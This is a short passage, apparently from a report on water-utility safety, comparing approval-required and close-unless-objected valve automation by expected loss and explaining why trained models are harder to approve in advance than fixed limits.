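Suppose nobody answers 5% of triggers. If the valve needs approval to close, it stays open in 5% of real contaminations. If it closes unless someone objects, it closes in those cases, but also on the 5% of false triggers that nobody answers. With the losses used earlier, 100 for an ignored contamination and 10 for a needless closure, an unanswered trigger should close the valve if it has more than about a 9% chance of being real (author's calculation). A utility with so many false triggers that the chance is lower should require approval or, better, reduce the false triggers first.

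A trained model is harder to approve in advance because engineers cannot examine its response to every possible combination of readings, though they can approve the fixed limits around it. Retraining also changes the model, so a utility that retrains every month would need twelve new approvals a year. The fixed limits need a new review only when the pipe, the storage or the town's demand for water changes.
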